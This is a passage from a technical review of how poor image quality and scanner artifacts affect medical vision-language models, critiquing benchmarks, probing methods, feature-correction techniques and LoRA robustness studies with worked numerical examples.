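The three groups contain different patients, and those with poor films were probably sicker. Patients who can walk to the X-ray room usually get a film on a stationary machine, while those in intensive care get one in bed from a portable machine, often lying down and struggling to breathe. Zhu and colleagues publish the share of patients with each finding in the two lower-quality groups.

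| Label | Mildly suboptimal | Severely suboptimal |
|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes and lines | 51.4% | 63.0% |
| Lung opacity | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Pleural effusion | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| No finding | 14.0% | 11.1% |

They take the increase in illness as further evidence that the system detects real quality problems, but the same pattern would appear if the system misclassified tubes and hazy lungs as poor image quality. They don't report these figures for the standard group, where the difference might be larger.

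Differences between patients can lower word overlap even if image quality has no effect. Reports on sicker patients contain fewer stock phrases, so they are harder to match word for word. The normal template shows how large this effect can be, because its text stays the same whatever the image quality. In Corbière and colleagues' tests, its ROUGE-L was 0.264 on IU-Xray, where most patients are healthy, and 0.208 on MIMIC-CXR. That difference is twice R2GenGPT's decline from standard to mild films, although the two collections also differ in writing style.

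The reports' writing style may also differ between the quality groups. Intensive-care patients have frequent X-rays, so their reports often describe what has changed since the last one, which a model can't determine without the earlier film. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) found that the way radiologists write the reference reports can change which of two models scores higher. When the metric was CheXbert F1, these reversals seldom changed the statistical conclusion about the pair.

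CheXbert F1, by contrast, tends to rise when disease is more common. Suppose a model detects 50% of effusions and raises a false alarm in 10% of patients without one. If 20 of 100 patients have an effusion, the model finds 10 and raises 8 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.53. If 40 have one, it finds 20 and raises 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61, even though it reads both sets of films equally well. Sicker patients could therefore hide a real decline in CheXbert F1 and exaggerate the decline in BLEU.

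The benchmark shows that reports on these poorer films match their references less closely in wording, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from image quality. A quick check would be to score the normal template on all three groups, since any decline in its score must come from the patients and their reports. A tester could also compare patients who have the same findings and were imaged on the same type of machine.

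Comparing scores within the 100 retake pairs would come closer to isolating the effect of image quality than comparing groups does, because both films in a pair show the same patient and can share one reference report. Zhu and colleagues use retake pairs to illustrate how a poor film can degrade a report, but they don't publish average scores for the 100 pairs.

### Dual-loop training

Zhu and colleagues also trained R2GenGPT to rely less on image quality. Their dual-loop method repeats four steps:

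1. Randomly divide the three quality groups into a support set and a query set, such as standard and severe films in one and mild films in the other.
2. Take a trial step that changes the model's parameters to reduce its error on the support films.
3. Measure the error on the query films with these trial parameters.
4. Update the original parameters to reduce that error.

If θ stands for the parameters, α for the size of the trial step, and gS and gQ for the gradients of the error on the support and query films, the error in step 3 is approximately:

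query error after the trial step ≈ query error at θ − α × (gS · gQ)

The dot product gS · gQ is positive when a change that helps on one set also helps on the other. Suppose a model has two parameters, gS is (2, 1), and α is 0.1. If gQ is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, and the trial step lowers the query error by about 0.3. If gQ is (1, −3), the dot product is −1, and the step raises the error by about 0.1. The method therefore favors parameters for which learning from one quality group also helps with the others.

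Zhu and colleagues argue that gradients agree across the groups when they come from signs of disease but not when they come from noise. This is reasonable, but they report no measurements of the gradients. The table shows how R2GenGPT's scores changed, including on 669 other poor films from the official MIMIC-CXR test set.

| Films | BLEU-4 | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.123 → 0.131 | 0.275 → 0.277 | 0.279 → 0.280 |
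| Mildly suboptimal | 0.092 → 0.103 | 0.291 → 0.321 | 0.255 → 0.269 |
| Severely suboptimal | 0.095 → 0.103 | 0.275 → 0.277 | 0.269 → 0.275 |
| Other poor films | 0.107 → 0.104 | 0.286 → 0.307 | 0.263 → 0.267 |

The method helped most on mild films and raised CheXbert F1 by only 0.002 on severe films, where help matters most. Zhu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so a change that small could easily be due to chance. The paper gives two values for the precision of the CheXbert labels on mild films after training, 0.411 in the table and 0.461 in the text. Precision was 0.353 before training, so the gain was either 0.058 or 0.108.

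The cause of the gains is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the ordinary version of R2GenGPT was trained on the same mix of good and poor films. If it wasn't, some of the improvement may come from the extra films instead of the two loops. Training both versions on identical data would show whether the loops themselves help.

### Faults and reader studies still missing

No published study appears to have measured how underexposure, patient rotation, low-dose CT noise or MRI motion alone affects generated reports. Zhu and colleagues mix all the faults that occur in chest films within their groups, and they acknowledge that CT and MRI still need testing. For low-dose CT, the nearest evidence is the loss of word overlap that Xu and colleagues found in free-text answers, but those answers, unlike reports, respond to a specific question.

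*MedProbCLIP* (2026) has the closest test of exposure and rotation, but it matches radiographs to existing reports rather than generating new ones. Noise reduced performance the most, and every model got worse as the rotation increased. The test also changed brightness and contrast, but this doesn't reproduce the photon noise of an underexposed film. *VisionCAD* (2025) generated reports from 500 original chest films and from copies restored by its own software. The language was about equally good for both, but the experiment tested the restoration rather than any particular scanner fault.

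A proper test would use the paired design with simulated artifacts, count missed and unsupported findings, and include a swapped image. It would also have to count warnings separately, because Corbière and colleagues' method discards remarks such as "limited evaluation", which describe the examination rather than the patient. A draft containing only a warning that the film was unreadable would therefore count as an empty report, with an average of 2.86 significant errors on MIMIC-CXR. The normal template, which gives every patient normal findings, has 2.53, even though the warning is clearly the better report when the film is unreadable.

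There also appears to be no reader study in which radiologists compare reports generated from good and poor versions of the same scan. Existing reader studies could provide some indirect evidence. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three thoracic radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 13.9% of their ratings of the hospital radiologists' reports. For the five models, the share ranged from 5.3% for AIRead to 43.0% for Lingshu. At least one author works for AIRead's maker, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

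Word overlap would have been a nearly useless metric in this study. The radiologists' reports had a median of 5 words and MedGemma's had 275. If a 275-word report contained every word of a five-word reference, its BLEU-1 would still be below 0.02.

Lim and colleagues compared results by the patient's sex and age and by the hospital radiologist's level of training, but not by image quality. About half the films were anteroposterior, the projection that bedside machines normally use, and the rest were posteroanterior. Every patient also had a chest CT on the same day, which shows how ill they were regardless of film quality. The researchers could use the existing ratings to compare the two projections among patients with similar CT findings.

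## Tracing failures to the image encoder and correcting them

When an artifact makes a model answer wrongly, the image encoder may have lost the detail that the answer depends on, or the detail may survive in the encoder's output and the language part may process it incorrectly. If the detail is lost, only a better encoder or a repeat scan will help, but if it survives, adjusting the features or retraining the language part might be enough.

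### Reading the features with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal numbers while leaving the network itself unchanged. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used probes to find out why models misread charts. It separated "perceptual" failures, where the encoder never represented the information, from "extraction" failures, where the language model didn't pick it up. The same approach would work for scans. To find out why a model misses tumors on MRI scans with motion, a tester would:

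1. Collect clean scans with and without tumors, and add motion to a copy of each.
2. Run both versions through the model and save the encoder's output.
3. Train one probe to detect tumors from the clean features and another to detect them from the degraded features.
4. Test both probes on degraded scans of new patients.

Both versions of a scan must be in the same set, either training or test, as they are in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026). Otherwise a probe could score well by recognizing the patient.

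| Probe trained on clean features | Probe trained on degraded features | Likely reason for the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The language part misreads features that still show the tumor |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information survives, but the artifact has changed how the features represent it |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The encoder has lost the tumor, or the image no longer shows it |

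Having a radiologist read the same degraded scans can help resolve the last case. If the radiologist still sees the tumors, the encoder is probably causing the failure.

Linear probes may be good enough for this. In *MedProb* (2026), they averaged about 81% accuracy on two models across three medical question sets, and small neural networks did no better. But an inaccurate probe at the encoder's output doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the best probes inside the language model outperformed probes on the features fed into it, so later layers can make information easier to read. Testers should therefore probe several stages, as *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) did for diagrams.

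Even when a probe is accurate, the model may not use what the probe finds. Activation patching tests whether it does. The tester runs the model on the degraded scan but replaces some of its internal numbers with those from the clean run. If the answer becomes correct, those numbers carried the missing information. Replacing the encoder's whole output would prove nothing, because the language part gets all its information about the scan from that output and would give the same answer as in the clean run. The tester has to replace only the numbers for the image patches around the tumor, or only part of one layer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models could recover the right answer when numbers were replaced only at text positions, so the tester should try replacements there as well as at image positions.

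Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that the language part often causes the failures. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) trained a model's language part to pay attention to emotion. Accuracy on the task rose by 44.5%, while a probe's accuracy rose by only 7.5%, which suggests that most of the information was already there.

*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to fool a model. The encoder's output shifted by about the same amount on average whether or not the attack succeeded, and the two groups of images diverged only around layers 15 to 18 of the language model's 28. However, a probe on the features entering the language model already separated the groups with an AUC of 0.86, so the encoder's output must have differed in some other way. Neither study used acquisition artifacts.

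### Five MRI encoders under seven artifacts

Mielcarz and colleagues studied image encoders without a language component. They used brain scans of 95 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor, in four MRI contrasts that make different tissues look bright: T1, T1 after an injection of contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. They applied seven artifacts at five settings each, producing 13,300 degraded volumes. Each encoder turned a volume into a single list of 512 to 2,048 numbers.

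#### Linear CKA

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the scans keep the same arrangement relative to one another after the artifact. Let X hold the features of the clean scans, with one row per scan, and let Y hold those of the degraded scans in the same order. After subtracting each column's average:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the arrangement is unchanged except for rotation and overall scale, and values near 0 mean little of it is left.

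With only one feature, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose three clean scans have the values 1, 2 and 3. If an artifact changes them to 2, 1 and 3, CKA is 0.25. If it changes them to 11, 12 and 13, CKA is 1, because every value has increased by 10. A language model trained on values between 1 and 3 might still misinterpret values between 11 and 13.

CKA can also be high between unrelated sets of features when there are few scans and many features. For 95 scans and two unrelated sets of 1,024 random features with equal variance, it averages about 0.92. Real features have most of their variance in far fewer directions, so their baseline is lower. A tester can measure this baseline by computing CKA with each clean scan paired with a different patient's degraded scan.

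#### RankMe

RankMe estimates how many independent directions the features use. It starts from the singular values σ of the feature matrix, which measure the spread along each direction:

p_j = σ_j / (sum of all σ)

RankMe = exp( −(sum over j of p_j × log p_j) )

Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one value makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. A sharp fall in RankMe under an artifact would mean the encoder had started to represent all the scans in nearly the same way.

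#### What the encoders did

| Encoder | Training data | Stable under | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many organs | Noise, blur, gamma changes, ghosting, Gibbs ringing | Spikes and strong bias fields, to a lesser degree than the others |
| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes from neuroimaging | Blur, gamma changes, ghosting, ringing | Spikes |
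| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain MRI scans | Ghosting, ringing | Noise, bias fields, spikes |
| BrainFM | About 7,800 real brain images, plus synthetic ones | Mild settings | Noise, blur, bias fields, ghosting, ringing, spikes |
| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain MRI scans | Very little | Most artifacts, with CKA near 0 for spikes, ghosting and ringing |

More training data didn't guarantee stability, since 3DINO was steadier overall than NeuroVFM after training on about a fiftieth as many volumes. The encoders also differ in architecture and training method, so Mielcarz and colleagues don't attribute the result to any one cause. Part of 3DINO's advantage in stability could come from the CKA metric, which has a higher floor for features that use more directions. 3DINO had the highest RankMe, a measure of how many directions the features use.

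For most encoders and artifacts, RankMe hardly changed, even where CKA fell a lot. The artifacts rearranged the scans' features without making them all alike. A change in features isn't always a fault. One of BrainFM's training tasks was to estimate the bias field, so its features have to change when the field does.

#### What stable features imply for answers

Mielcarz and colleagues also ran TumorSynth, a separate network that outlines brain tissue and tumors, on the same scans. Ghosting changed its outlines the most. The average overlap (Dice) between its outlines on clean and ghosted scans was 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the strongest. The same ghosting had little effect on the features of 3DINO, NeuroVFM and Neuro-SimCLR.

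One possible reason is that each encoder's features summarized the whole volume. A lesion that covers a few patches contributes little to such a summary, so a ghost could hide it and leave CKA close to 1. An encoder that ignores small details would also look very stable. Vision-language models usually receive separate features for each patch, so a tester should measure the change at the patches that show the lesion and check whether large changes predict answer flips. High CKA for whole scans is weak evidence that a model's answers will hold up. Answers may also hold up when CKA is low, because the language model may be able to use the altered features.

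### Shifting degraded features back toward clean ones

Xu and colleagues, who built RobustMed-Bench, tried to correct the features of Qwen2.5-VL without retraining it. Their method has five steps:

1. Take 100 pairs of clean and degraded images and save the encoder's features at every layer.
2. At each layer, divide the features for each combination of scan type and artifact into eight clusters. Clean images of each scan type get their own clusters.
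3. When a new image arrives, find the nearest cluster center at each layer. The layers then vote on the scan type and artifact. If the vote is "clean," leave the image alone.
4. Otherwise, find the nearest cluster for that artifact at each layer. Subtract the degraded features from the clean ones for every pair in the cluster, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction of these differences.
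5. Add a small multiple of that direction to the new image's features:

corrected features = features + 0.05 × direction

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because PCA normally subtracts the average first, which here removes the average shift from degraded to clean features. If two pairs differ by (10, 1) and (10, −1), their shared shift is (10, 0), but ordinary PCA returns the direction (0, 1). PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so the correction could push features away from the clean ones. The paper doesn't explain how its method handles either problem, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.

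The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy in percent on fixed-option questions.

| Artifact | SLAKE, clean | SLAKE, degraded → corrected | OmniMedVQA, clean | OmniMedVQA, degraded → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI motion | 77.05 | 70.49 → 75.41 | 73.62 | 68.71 → 70.55 |
| MRI aliasing | 77.05 | 54.10 → 60.26 | 73.62 | 48.77 → 53.07 |
| MRI banding | 77.05 | 75.41 → 77.00 | 73.62 | 69.33 → 72.39 |
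| CT missing views | 73.48 | 59.85 → 63.14 | 54.68 | 47.78 → 48.77 |
| CT low dose | 73.48 | 65.91 → 67.92 | 54.68 | 43.10 → 45.57 |
| X-ray movement | 88.89 | 80.56 → 87.50 | 78.35 | 72.24 → 74.59 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points on SLAKE and 2.5 on OmniMedVQA. The OmniMedVQA figures are consistent with 4 to 14 more correct answers per artifact, out of 326 to 425 questions. Most of these gains could individually be due to chance, but it would be surprising to see a gain in every comparison if the correction did nothing.

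The gains also give some indication of where the errors arise. The shift comes from other images, so it can't restore a lesion that the encoder has lost. If a corrected answer is right for a good reason, the information must have survived in the degraded features. On OmniMedVQA, the correction recovered about a quarter of the average drop. The remaining errors may involve lost information, or this method may be unable to correct them.

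#### How the settings affect the gains

Xu and colleagues tried different numbers of clusters on low-dose CT questions from SLAKE. Without any correction, accuracy was 65.91%.

| Clusters | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after correction | 61.36% | 65.15% | 62.88% | 67.92% | 69.70% |

With one, two or four clusters, the correction did more harm than good. The researchers chose eight, which gave the best free-text score. The scores for eight clusters match the main results exactly, so the researchers apparently chose the number using the test questions, which tends to exaggerate gains.

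Another concern is that the paper doesn't specify whether images in the 100 pairs also appear in the test set. If they do, the method may already have stored the exact difference between the clean and degraded versions of a test image.

#### Artifacts and severities outside the clusters

The clusters already covered all six artifacts in the test, and Xu and colleagues report no test on an unfamiliar artifact or severity. The method has no category for unfamiliar artifacts, so it would have to match a CT image with metal streaks to clean CT, low dose, missing views or some other stored condition.

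Matching an unfamiliar artifact to the wrong correction could push the image's features further from where they should be. Xu and colleagues suggest this can happen with VTI, an older method that corrects every image in the same general direction. In their tests on SLAKE, VTI lowered accuracy from 59.85% to 56.06% for CT with missing views and from 65.91% to 61.36% for low-dose CT.

New artifact severities are a milder problem, but the method uses a fixed step size. Two images in the same cluster get the same shift even if one is much noisier, so the method could overcorrect one and undercorrect the other.

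The paper also doesn't report accuracy on clean images after they pass through the method. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 questions, 900 about clean scans and 100 about degraded ones. A gain of 2.5 points on the degraded scans adds 2.5 correct answers. If the method misclassifies a tenth of the clean scans as degraded and accuracy on those falls by 3 points, the hospital loses 2.7 correct answers and would be slightly better off without the method.

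### Low-rank adaptation in RobustMedCLIP and MedFM-Robust

Another option is to retrain part of the encoder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA's added weights form two thin matrices, whose product corrects an original weight matrix W:

new W = W + A × B

If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, A is 768 by 16 and B is 16 by 768, so training adjusts only 24,576 numbers.

Imam and colleagues used this method to make RobustMedCLIP from BiomedCLIP. They trained it on up to 10% of the clean training images from each dataset and tested it on degraded images. They call this few-shot training, though for retinal scans 10% is about 9,000 images. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven generic corruptions at five severities to blood cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and retinal OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. It has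 no CT or MRI images. They also tested CLIP, MedCLIP and UniMedCLIP.

| Images | BiomedCLIP, clean → corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8.6% → 8.3% | 80.1% → 42.7% |
| Mammograms | 46.9% → 48.6% | 60.7% → 60.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 37.5% → 38.0% | 60.9% → 50.8% |
| Retinal photographs | 20.9% → 21.0% | 79.4% → 71.6% |
| Retinal OCT | 20.7% → 22.1% | 67.7% → 48.2% |

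RobustMedCLIP was more accurate on corrupted images in every row of the table, but mostly because it had learned the task. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on clean images was already so low that corruption could hardly reduce it. On clean chest X-rays, CLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP all scored 37.50%, which suggests that each model gave every image the same label.

RobustMedCLIP's result on mammograms, which have only two labels, is also less impressive than it looks. UniMedCLIP scored 39.57% under every condition, presumably by always choosing the same label. Always choosing the other label would score 60.43%, almost the same as RobustMedCLIP. On corrupted retinal photographs, ordinary CLIP beat RobustMedCLIP by 7 points.

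More training on clean images didn't always improve accuracy on corrupted ones. When Imam and colleagues raised the share of blood cell images from 7% to 10%, accuracy on clean images rose from 73.3% to 80.1%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 44.8% to 42.7%.

#### Why the two studies disagree

Imam and colleagues conclude that LoRA improves robustness. Cui and colleagues found it the least robust of the tuning methods they compared for segmentation.

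Much of the conflict arises because Imam and colleagues compared LoRA with no tuning on the task, while Cui and colleagues compared it with other ways of tuning. LoRA could easily be better than no tuning and worse than full fine-tuning.

The two studies also used different measures. Imam and colleagues scored each model by its errors on corrupted images relative to CLIP's, so a model that is more accurate in general scores better. Cui and colleagues measured the drop from the clean score. By that measure, RobustMedCLIP is more fragile than BiomedCLIP on all five kinds of images, and its score drops 37 points on blood cells. The two sets of results agree fairly well when compared this way.

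The task and training images may also matter. Labeling a whole image requires less precision than outlining a structure. RobustMedCLIP was trained on small samples of clean images across five kinds of imaging, while Cui and colleagues fine-tuned segmentation models and don't mention degraded images in the training data.

The segmentation result also varies. Under general corruptions, SAM-Med2D lost about 0.05 in overlap with LoRA and 0.02 with full fine-tuning. For MedSAM, the average losses were 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning. On brain tumor MRI, MedSAM lost less with LoRA (0.014 against 0.022), but its overlap on clean images was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for full fine-tuning. This is evidence against LoRA as Cui and colleagues used it with SAM-Med2D, and much weaker evidence against LoRA in general.

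A fair test would fine-tune the same model on the same images in two ways, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Repeating both with degraded images added to the training data would show whether the tuning method or the data matters more. It is similarly unclear what caused the gains when Zhu and colleagues trained on poor-quality chest X-rays.

### Retesting a correction

A tester should finalize all settings, such as the number of clusters, before looking at the test questions, and keep each patient's images in only one part of the data. The correction then needs three further tests.

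To test a correction on unseen artifacts, the tester can leave one artifact out when building the clusters or training the model, test on it, and repeat this for each of the others. The tester also needs to hold out severities, for example by building the correction on scans at a quarter of the usual dose and testing it at a half and a tenth. For a method that shifts features, a useful control is a shift of the same size in a random direction. If the random shift raises accuracy as much, little of the method's gain comes from undoing the artifact.

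The tester should run clean images through the whole method, including the step that decides whether to correct them, and count the answers that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If 5% of answers flip, it takes about 1,900 independent questions to measure the change in accuracy to within 1 percentage point.

Real degraded scans are the hardest to find. The MR-ART scans of volunteers lying still and nodding would show whether a correction built on simulated motion also prevents false alarms under real motion. To check for missed disease, the tester would need spoiled scans and their repeats from hospital archives. The tester should report sensitivity and specificity separately, because a correction that only makes a model label more scans abnormal would also find more tumors.
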